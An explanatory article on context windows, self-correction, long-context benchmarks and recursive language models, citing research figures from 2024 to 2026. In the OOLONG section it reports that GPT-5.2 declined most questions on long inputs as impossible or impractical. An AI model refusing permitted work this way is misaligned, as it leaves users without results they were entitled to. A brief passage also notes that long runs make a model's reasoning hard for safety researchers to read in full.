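# Long context and self-correction in frontier language models, and why they matter for safety

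## What a context window is and what it means for a model to correct itself

A large language model is a computer program that takes text, such as a question, a document or a half-written program, and produces what should come next. How well the models of late 2026 do on hard tasks depends a good deal on their context window, which is the most text they can take into account at once. It also depends on self-correction, which means finding and fixing errors in their own work during a task.

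Long jobs call for both a large context window and self-correction, because the model needs room for everything that has happened so far and, over enough steps, something will go wrong. AI companies now advertise their models for such work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable public model for technical work, describes a system that stays on a problem for days and "questions and verifies its own work". In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) recommends Google's strongest model for its "long horizon capabilities", or ability to finish tasks that take many steps.

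### One token at a time

Language models handle text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one may take three or four. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *CompLLM* (Berton, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on compressing long inputs, reports vocabularies of about 262,000 tokens for Google's Gemma 3 models and 151,000 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

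A language model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. To get a whole answer, the software appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until a stopping condition holds. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) presents this procedure as a loop of a few lines. The model keeps no separate memory between passes, so whatever it needs to carry forward about the task must be in the text or follow from it.

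Inside the model, tokens pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Engineers call this design a transformer. In each layer, attention lets every token draw on the ones before it. The layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. For token number $i$, with queries $q$, keys $k$, values $v$ and lists of length $d$:

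$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

Through attention, a function's name on line 900 of a program can pick up information from the function's definition on line 12. The attention formula does not depend on the distance between the two, but in practice models use some parts of a long text less well than others.

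These comparisons make long text take a lot of computation. The first token has one key to compare with, the second has two, and the $n$-th has $n$, so reading $n$ tokens takes $1+2+\dots+n = n(n+1)/2$ comparisons each time a layer applies attention. That is about half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens. Text that is a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons, so computer scientists say that the number of comparisons grows on the order of $n^2$.

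Writing takes less computation per token. The software stores the keys and values of everything the model has read so far in the KV cache, so for each new token the model only compares one query with about $n$ stored keys. For $T$ new tokens after a prompt of $n$, Berton and colleagues give a total on the order of $T(n+T)$, because the new tokens also attend to one another. In their experiments, they compress every two prompt tokens into one, which halves $n$. On a small Gemma 3 model with a long prompt, this cut the wait for the first output token by up to a factor of four, as quadratic scaling predicts. When the model went on to write 10,000 tokens, the speedup approached a factor of two, because most of the computation then went into writing, which scales linearly with $n$.

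All this describes standard attention. Some models skip part of the comparisons, and the other work in each layer grows only in proportion to the text's length. Prices track the growth in computation loosely at best. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a doubled input price for the whole request once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic's developer guide page *Context windows* lists the same rate at any length for the company's million-token models.

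### From two thousand tokens to a million

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. OpenAI's GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020, enough for a few pages, and the standard version of GPT-4 started with 8,192 in 2023. GPT-5.2 had 400,000 in December 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. GPT-6 Astra has 1,050,000, of which up to 922,000 can be input and up to 128,000 output. TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same limits for the version OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. In six years the window of OpenAI's leading model has grown about 500-fold, and with standard attention, reading a full window would take about 260,000 times as many comparisons between tokens.

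Anthropic's models have reached the same size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million for the September 2026 model, and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists one million for its November successor. Large windows are no longer limited to the most expensive models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the company's small models.

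How much text fits in a context window depends on how the model divides text into tokens. A million tokens hold roughly 555,000 English words on Anthropic's current models, about a quarter less than the 750,000 or so on its older ones, because the company changed its method of dividing text. Artificial Analysis estimates that a million tokens fill about 1,500 A4 pages.

A model may use a text poorly even when it fits in the window. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. So the effective context, the length over which a model still performs well on a given kind of task, is often much shorter than the window.

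### Why writing steps down adds computing power

Attention processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which makes reading fast, but the layers run one after another and their number is fixed. In a model with 80 layers, the longest chain of dependent operations behind any single token is 80 layers long, however hard the question is. This is enough for many problems, because the work can be done in parallel, but others have no known shortcut. For example, finding out what a program prints after 10,000 steps generally requires working through the steps in order, since each uses the result of the one before.

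A model can get around this limit by writing out its intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Once the result of the first step is in the text, the next pass starts again at the first layer with that result in its input. Writing a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes, which allows up to 80,000 layers in series instead of 80. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers allowed to write a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The theorem shows what some setting of the model's internal numbers could achieve, but not whether training would find that setting.

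Chains of thought can be long. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, wrote an average of 28,771 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. That much text would fill GPT-3's window fourteen times. Long reasoning is the most familiar form of test-time compute, the computing a model does while it works on a task, and it leaves less room in the window for everything else. Anthropic's older models drop the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. Its newer models keep it by default, which lets them build on their previous thinking but fills the window sooner.

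### The agent loop

To do anything besides produce text, a model needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. The model writes text that ends in a request, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command and appends the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes again, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a request. A model in such a loop is called an agent, and the full record of one attempt is called its trajectory.

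Suppose a user asks an agent to add a function that computes the median of a list of numbers and to make sure the project's twelve tests pass. The token counts below are illustrative.

| Step | The model writes | The scaffold adds | Tokens in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Instructions, tool descriptions, the request (3,100) | 3,100 |
| 1 | A short plan and a command to open the file (200) | The file (2,400) | 5,700 |
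| 2 | Reasoning and a first version of the function (500) | Confirmation of the edit (50) | 6,250 |
| 3 | A command to run the tests (50) | A report: 11 pass, 1 fails (900) | 7,200 |
| 4 | Reasoning and a repaired function (550) | Confirmation of the edit (50) | 7,800 |
| 5 | A command to run the tests again (50) | A report: all 12 pass (250) | 8,100 |
| 6 | A closing message to the user (100) | | 8,200 |

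The first version of the function sorts the list and returns the element in the middle. That works for five numbers but not for four, where there is no middle element and the median is the average of the two central ones. The report in step 3 shows that for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 the function returned 3 instead of the expected 2.5. With that result in its context, the model works out the cause in step 4 and rewrites the function.

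The model wrote only 1,450 of the 8,200 tokens. It reads the rest more than once, because each of the six calls to the model includes the whole record up to that point. The calls contain 38,150 tokens of input in total. Providers make this affordable by keeping the KV cache from one call to the next. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.20 per million for text already in the cache. Cached text still takes up as much of the context window as fresh text.

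This trajectory grows by 850 tokens a step, so at that rate an agent would fill a million-token window after about 1,200 steps. Some of Anthropic's models, including Claude Sonnet 5, receive a count of their remaining tokens after each tool use, which lets them plan around that limit. The company's software rejects any request whose input is too long, and on recent models it stops an answer that reaches the end of the window.

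In compaction, the software replaces the earlier parts of the trajectory with a summary so that the model can keep working. In the median example, the summary might record that the function now exists, that the first version failed on lists of even length, and that all twelve tests pass. This could reduce five thousand tokens to fifty. The text of the file and the exact wording of the test report would be gone, so if the model needed them later, it would have to open the file or run the tests again. A remark the user made once, six hours earlier, would be harder to recover. Developers can also choose a milder method, such as deleting only old tool results.

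An earlier result showed that a model that compacts its own text into summaries can solve every problem that a computer can solve with a memory the size of the model's window. Yang and colleagues build on this result and prove that no other way of managing a single running text does better. Without summaries, every step permanently uses up space, so the window limits how long the model can work. Summaries free up space, so the work can run far longer than the window, and the window limits only how much the model has to keep at one time. But a proof of this kind can assume that summaries preserve whatever later steps will need, while a real model has to write its summary before it is clear what they will need.

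### Correcting work, learning to correct, and building better AI

The agent in the example fixed its mistake because a test failed. The test report is external feedback, meaning information from outside the model about whether its work is right. If the model had instead reread its function before running anything and noticed the trouble with lists of even length, that would have been intrinsic self-correction, in which the model has no outside signal. The distinction is important because a model that rereads its own work may repeat its original error or talk itself out of a correct answer, while a failed test gives it new information to reason from. Tests can miss errors too. If none of the twelve tests had used a list of even length, the faulty function would have passed.

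Intrinsic checking is common in the reasoning of current models, but Rodionov and colleagues show that it depends on what else is in the context window. They gave models the same problems alone and after a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays. With the plays in front, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% less reasoning on the olympiad problems, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. In a related model, Qwen3-32B, tested on easier mathematics problems, most of the reduction in reasoning came after the first candidate answer, where double-checking happens. That part shrank by 36%, while the model reached its first candidate answer only about 12% sooner.

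In a further experiment, the researchers took nearly finished pieces of reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write the ending again with different amounts of irrelevant text in front of the problem. The model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. Words that tend to begin a second look, such as "wait" and "alternatively", also became much rarer with the added text. Because the reasoning up to the cut was identical, the irrelevant text must have caused the difference.

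The drop in accuracy from the missing checks varied a great deal. On a set of graduate-level science questions, adding the Shakespeare text lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 78.3% to 57.6%. On the same questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 74% less reasoning when an unrelated problem came earlier in the conversation, but its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so much of its checking there was apparently unnecessary. None of the models in the study is a flagship of late 2026, and the size of the effect may well differ in newer models.

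Self-correction within a task changes only the text in the window. The model that repaired the median function is unchanged, and it could make the same mistake in a fresh conversation. Training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many problems and adjust its internal numbers to make the successful attempts more likely. Rodionov and colleagues credit this technique with bringing out habits such as self-verification. They also gave a standard mathematics test to versions of the open reasoning model Olmo 3 from three successive training stages. The average length of its reasoning rose from 2,671 tokens to 3,051 and then 3,664, while its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.5% and then rose to 95.2%.

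"Recursive self-correction" refers only to a model repeatedly going over its own work on a task. Recursive self-improvement is a much larger idea, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce a more capable AI system, which then does the same for its successor. The two can overlap. Anthropic recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for machine-learning research in which the model tries a change, measures the effect and tries again. An agent doing that job corrects itself in the same way as the one with the median function, but it contributes to recursive self-improvement only if the research produces a better AI system.

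Safety researchers care about long context and self-correction because a short test can miss behavior that appears only after days of work and many rounds of revision. They also rely on the model's written reasoning to follow what it is doing, and a long run can produce more reasoning than anyone can read in full.

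## What models learn from very long prompts, and what they miss

### Learning Kalamang from a book

A long context window can give a model an ability it did not get from training. The best-known case is from early 2024, when Google introduced Gemini 1.5, its first family of models with a million-token window. Google tested it on Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. The prompt contained a 500-page grammar of the language, a word list and about 400 sentences with translations. Google reported that the model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

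The evidence for that comparison was thin. Aycock, Stap and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. The person in the comparison was not fluent in Kalamang and rated both the model's translations and their own.

Aycock and colleagues also tested which part of the book helped the model translate. The book contains explanations of grammar, such as how the language marks the object of a verb, and more than 1,000 example sentences with English translations. They separated the two and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family. They scored the model's translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the words and letter sequences matched a reference translation.

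| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's example sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| All the sentence pairs and the word list, no explanations | 40.7 | 46.6 |

Most of the benefit came from the book's examples. The explanations added nothing for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, Gemini scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the explanations contain some Kalamang words that the test sentences need. Across all their prompts, the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well. They also trained a small translation model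 on the book's sentence pairs alone, and it scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book.

This result leaves open whether models can learn grammar from a book. The study used one inexpensive model and automatic scoring, and grammatical information did help with a different task, labeling the parts of Kalamang words. A summary of the language's grammatical features plus the book's examples gave 46.1% accuracy on that task, compared with 40.1% for the whole book. Google's basic point also holds, since Gemini could barely translate Kalamang without the prompt and did far better with it.

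Both studies are dated. Gemini 1.5 came before models that write long chains of thought by default. Aycock and colleagues suggested that the long explanations may have made the useful examples harder to find, and since then models have improved most at finding information in long prompts.

### Finding one fact, tracking several, using every line

How well a model handles a long text depends on the task. In the simplest test, called needle in a haystack, researchers hide one sentence in a long document and ask the model about it. Models were close to perfect at this by 2025, but the question often shares words with the hidden sentence, so the model can succeed by matching them.

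RULER, a 2024 benchmark by Hsieh and colleagues, added harder tasks. Some require the model to follow a chain of references through the text or find the most common words in a long random list. Others require it to answer ordinary questions using information in one or more of many documents. As the text grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on one RULER question set and from 71.2% to 63.2% on another. So a model's effective context depends on the task and on how large a drop in score the user will accept.

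Another widely used test, OpenAI's MRCR, consists of a long conversation with many similar requests, such as several for a poem on the same topic. The model has to reproduce, say, the second of those poems. It can't find the right poem by word matching alone, because the wrong ones look much like it. But the answer depends on only a small part of the text.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) asks questions for which the model may need nearly every line of the prompt. One half of the benchmark uses thousands of short texts, such as phone messages or film reviews, each with a date and a user number. A question might be whether spam was more common before or after a certain date. Classifying one message is easy, but the model has to classify them all and count the results. The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for four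 or five hours per episode. The correct answers come from fans' hand counts of the dice rolls and spells.

| Model | Short texts, 8,000 tokens | Short texts, 128,000 tokens | Game transcripts, 55,000 tokens | Game transcripts, 175,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

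All four models scored much lower on longer prompts, even well within their context windows. To test whether the models were misclassifying the messages, Bertsch and colleagues labeled each one with its correct category. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, depending on the model, so most of the difficulty lay in picking out the right entries and adding them up.

Some of the low scores come from models that gave no answer. With 256,000 tokens of short texts, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and otherwise called the task impossible or impractical. GPT-5 attempted 83%. When GPT-5.2 attempted a question, it was right more often than GPT-5 (53% against 45%), so its low score partly reflects how few it attempted. At the same length, Gemini 3 Pro used up its whole output allowance on reasoning before reaching an answer in 45% of cases.

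For the short texts, developers can get around this by having a model sort each message separately and ordinary code do the counting, which is close to what recursive language models do. Conversations are harder to split up. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when Bertsch and colleagues gave it a simple search tool for the game transcripts than when it read them whole.

### More text, same question

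On OOLONG, a longer text also gives the model more to count, so a lower score could just mean the task got harder. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) kept the task the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that all became less reliable as the text grew. Chroma, which produced the report, sells a database for finding relevant passages, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but it also published the code needed to repeat the tests.

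In one experiment, models had to search a long text for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, which was "to write every week". The researchers then added distractors, sentences that almost fit the question, such as advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer texts. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Accuracy also fell faster with length when the wording of the question and the answer was less similar.

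Hong and colleagues also found that models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were shuffled than when the text read normally. They had expected the opposite, because an out-of-place sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay, and they offer no firm explanation for the result.

Another test used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The full histories averaged 113,000 tokens, but only about 300 were relevant to the question. Every model did better when given only the relevant tokens than when given the full history. Letting models reason before answering helped in both cases, but they still did worse with the full history.

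These experiments don't show whether a model misses the relevant text or finds it and then uses it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested these two possibilities separately in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took ordinary short problems, put the information at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. In a separate run, they had the model copy out the information and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 out of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy on those problems was still 24.2% lower than in the short version.

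Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain nothing distracting, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they blocked attention to the filler, so its attention weights were zero and the model could use only the information and the question, as in the short version. The only difference was the greater distance between the two. With 30,000 blocked tokens between them, Llama's accuracy at adding up three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%, and on school mathematics from 86.1% to 66.5%.

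The likely cause is how models represent the order of tokens. The basic attention formula ignores distance, so developers add information about each token's position. Du and colleagues connect their results to earlier work suggesting that training biases how models handle different positions. A model with such a bias could do worse at large distances even when nothing lies in between.

The effect was much smaller in stronger models, at least with blank filler. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on exam questions, and still added numbers perfectly. Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. These were leading models of 2024, so the large losses in Llama are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

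Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. The model first copies out the relevant passages, then solves the problem in a fresh prompt containing only those passages. On school mathematics problems with 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on RULER questions. The method depends on the model copying out the right passages.

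### Less reasoning and fewer second looks

Surrounding text also shortens the reasoning that models do before answering. Rodionov and colleagues, whose April 2026 experiments with Shakespeare's plays came up earlier, found this in all five models they tested on olympiad mathematics. In three models they examined more closely on easier problems, the reasoning after the first candidate answer, where double-checking happens, shrank most.

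| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after the plays | Change | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after the plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% | 82.8% | 80.3% |

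The models that cut their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy. With only five models, this could be a coincidence, and the plays might also harm accuracy directly. In a closer look at Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, most of the losses were on medium and hard problems. That makes sense if the models mainly cut checking, since their first answer to an easy problem is often right.

Even a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on an easier set of mathematics problems, and longer passages cut it by about half. A second problem in the same message can do more damage than the plays. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview was given two unrelated olympiad problems at once, it wrote 41% less reasoning per problem and its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 67.0%.

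The models did not seem confused. When Rodionov and colleagues read Qwen3-32B's reasoning, they found at most a short remark that the plays were irrelevant before the model went on with the mathematics. But the model reported more confidence when the irrelevant text was present. The researchers again cut off the end of reasoning written after the plays, but this time they asked the model how confident it was in the solution so far. It gave the highest confidence rating 41% of the time with no irrelevant text in front of the reasoning, and 85% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of the same reasoning. A model that is surer of an unfinished solution has less reason to check it, which fits the finding that these models stopped sooner.

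The irrelevant text made models check their work less and also made the checks they did less useful. Rodionov and colleagues took finished reasoning from the runs with the plays, added the words "Wait, let's check everything again", and let the model continue. With the plays still in the prompt, Gemma 4's accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they removed the plays before the model continued, accuracy rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it reached on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B showed the same pattern with smaller gains, from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them.

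Asking for more effort helped only a little. When the prompt demanded maximum effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more reasoning after the plays, but this was still only half of what it wrote under the same demand when given the problem alone. Its accuracy fell slightly, while Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-27B gained a few points. Training restored the length of the reasoning more than its accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues further trained a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples with irrelevant text mixed in. Afterwards, its reasoning was almost as long with 32,000 irrelevant tokens in the prompt as without them, but its accuracy was 93.8% with them and 96.1% without, a gap of 2.3 points compared with about three before this training.

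The effect could matter for agents, because much of an agent's context is irrelevant to its current step, such as files it opened hours ago. But Rodionov and colleagues did not test agents, and an agent's old files, unlike the Shakespeare text, are sometimes useful. The effect also does not occur with all long prompts. On OOLONG, where every line matters to the answer, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned for so long that it ran out of room.

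### Scores at a million tokens

Models quickly got better at finding things in very long texts during 2026. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared the scores of the three largest developers' models on the hardest version of MRCR, which hides eight similar items in the conversation. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts between 512,000 and a million tokens. GPT-5.2 had looked nearly perfect a few months earlier, but its published results stopped at 256,000 tokens, and the weakness appeared only when OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on longer texts.

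By September, OpenAI had reported scores for GPT-6 Astra of 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens, and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000. The company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 73.8% and 91.5% respectively. For this kind of task, GPT-6 Astra's effective context is nearly as long as its window. It has largely overcome the difficulty that the models in Chroma's tests had with picking one passage out of several that look alike.

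Scores are lower on GraphWalks, where the prompt lists the links in a large network and the model has to work outward from a starting point. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on networks that fill 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on those that fill a million, according to the website Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, scored 85.9 and 68.1. Longer prompts contain larger networks, so part of the drop reflects a harder problem. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on a simpler task in the same benchmark, finding the points that link directly to a given one.

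A model that is good at finding passages may still do poorly at counting or combining them. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but scored far below GPT-5 on OOLONG, mostly because it declined so many questions. OOLONG's published results stop at the generation of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Rodionov and colleagues tested mostly mid-sized models. The 2026 scores therefore show that the best models can find what they need in a million tokens, but not whether they check their reasoning as carefully there as on a short prompt.

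## Recursive language models and inputs longer than the window

Even a million-token window is too small for some inputs. A thousand web documents can run to ten million tokens, and a large code repository to four million. Compaction makes room but loses details, and some questions depend on nearly all of them. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed keeping the prompt outside the model's window. The model writes programs that search the prompt, cut it into pieces and send the pieces to other copies of itself, which makes the method recursive. The method works with existing models because it is only a scaffold around them.

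### How the method works

To the user, a recursive language model looks like an ordinary one, with text going in and text coming out. In between, the scaffold runs a loop:

1. The scaffold opens a programming environment and stores the whole prompt there as a variable. It also adds a function that sends any piece of text to a model and returns the reply.
2. The scaffold tells the main model, or root, how long the prompt is, how it begins and how to access it. The root does not see the rest.
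3. The root writes code. The code might print a passage, search for a word, or split the prompt into pieces and send each piece to a model with a question.
4. The scaffold runs the code. The results stay in variables, and the root sees only a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code stores a value in a variable called Final, which the scaffold returns to the user.

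The root's own window fills slowly because each step adds so little to it. If each step added 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's input limit of 272,000 tokens would allow 136 steps, and each step could start thousands of calls.

The recursion depth determines what those calls can do. At depth 0, the root can run code but cannot call other models. At depth 1, it can also call ordinary models, which see only the text the root sends them. At depth 2 or more, a called model gets its own programming environment and can make further calls.

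Zhang and colleagues compare their loop with a similar-looking agent that can also run code, search and delegate work to other models. That agent starts with the prompt in its window, so a long prompt must be compacted or it will overflow the window. The recursive model instead starts with a variable that stands for the prompt, and its code can process a prompt of ten million characters as well as one of ten.

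The ordinary agent also has to write its final answer token by token, so the answer can't be longer than the model's output limit. The recursive model can assemble an answer from many pieces in a variable and return it without reading all of it.

Delegation is perhaps the most important difference. An ordinary agent has to write out every request to another model, which in practice limits it to a few. A recursive language model can make requests from a loop in code, so a short program can start one call for every page of the prompt, or for every pair of pages.

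### Listing every pair

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, OOLONG-Pairs, to show why loops matter. Its prompts use data from OOLONG, the test from the previous section in which nearly every line counts. Each line contains a general-knowledge question and the number of the user who asked it. One task is to list every pair of users who have both asked about a description, an abstract concept or an abbreviation. The prompt does not give the categories, so a model has to read each question to find out. In simplified form, a root could write:

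```python
labels = []
for batch in batches_of_100(prompt):
    labels += ask_model("Give each question's user and category", batch)
users = {user for user, category in labels if category in wanted}
Final = [(a, b) for a in users for b in users if a < b]
```

If $N$ users qualify, the first can pair with $N-1$ others, the second with $N-2$ who are left, and so on:

$$(N-1)+(N-2)+\dots+1=\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

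Four users make 6 pairs and eight make 28. Doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so the work of listing all the pairs among $N$ users grows on the order of $N^2$.

In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Coder labeled 787 questions this way and found 131 qualifying users, who form 8,515 pairs. The code built the list of pairs in two milliseconds. A model writing out the same list would need about 85,000 tokens, at roughly ten tokens a pair, although the prompt was only 32,000 tokens long.

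In this task the list grows with $N^2$, but the amount of reading grows only with the number of questions, because a model labels each question once. Other tasks, such as finding contradictions between witness statements, need a separate judgment for every pair. With 787 statements, that would take 309,291 judgments. A loop can make that many calls, but few users would want to pay for them.

Qwen3-Coder's run still failed. With the finished list in a variable, the root model checked it, printed statistics about it, and then relabeled the questions several times. When the scaffold finally prompted the model for an answer, it wrote one from scratch, and the answer was wrong. The model had no external signal that the first list was good, so it kept redoing work that needed no correction.

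### Scores and costs

Most experiments used GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the recursive calls. Besides OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, the tests included questions about code repositories and BrowseComp+, a set of research questions that each come with 1,000 documents. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with the prompt saved in a file.

| Method, with GPT-5 | Code repositories, 23,000 to 4.2M tokens | BrowseComp+, 6M to 11M tokens | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
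|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The largest gain is on OOLONG-Pairs, where both missing and wrong pairs lower the score. Compaction had no effect there because a 32,000-token prompt fits easily in GPT-5's window. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored only 6.5 using Claude Opus 4.1 with the prompt in a file. But the benchmark has only 20 tasks, and the method's inventors designed it.

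On BrowseComp+, the documents never fit in the context window, so GPT-5 alone scored zero. Most of the improvement over that score came from moving the documents out of the window, and recursion added little. OpenCode beat the depth-1 recursive language model by 2.7 points, or about four questions out of 150.

One example shows why code was enough. The task was to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. GPT-5 guessed the likely stew and region from what it already knew, then used code to search 8.3 million tokens for those words. It found a promising document, had another model read it, checked the answer with two more calls, and returned the right name. The run cost eight cents because the models left most of the text unread.

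Keyword search does not work on OOLONG, because the model has to judge what each question is about. Without recursive calls (depth 0), the recursive model scored 8 points below GPT-5 alone, and with them it scored 12 points above. Across three benchmarks of varying difficulty, the recursive model was consistently better only on prompts longer than about 16,000 tokens.

At depth 1, a recursive run on an OOLONG task cost $0.43 on average, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. A BrowseComp+ question cost $0.99 on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would cost $1.50 to $2.75, if they fit in its window. Costs varied widely between runs. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few recursive runs went on far too long.

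The comparison with compaction is less controlled because, to save money, the researchers had the very small GPT-5-nano write the summaries in the GPT-5 experiments. On 20 BrowseComp+ questions, however, summaries by GPT-5 did about as well. Qwen3-Coder wrote its own summaries and scored 38.0 on BrowseComp+ at $8.98 per question. With recursion at depth 1, it scored 44.7 at $0.84 per question.

Greater depth did not help every model. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised Qwen3-Coder's score on BrowseComp+ from 44.7 to 68.0 but lowered its score on OOLONG from 48.0 to 26.0. The model often makes syntax errors in its code, and at greater depth the models it calls make them too. It also tended to make hundreds or thousands of calls for a simple task where GPT-5 made about ten, so the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

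Small models perform poorly as roots because they are weaker at writing code, but a small amount of training helps considerably. Zhang and colleagues collected about 1,000 trajectories in which Qwen3-Coder had acted as the root, used a program to fix common formatting mistakes, and trained the small model Qwen3-8B to imitate them. The training took 48 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips. The trained model's scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28% across the four benchmarks, and it ran more than three times faster. The training tasks came from a different benchmark, so the model had learned general skills for working in the programming environment.

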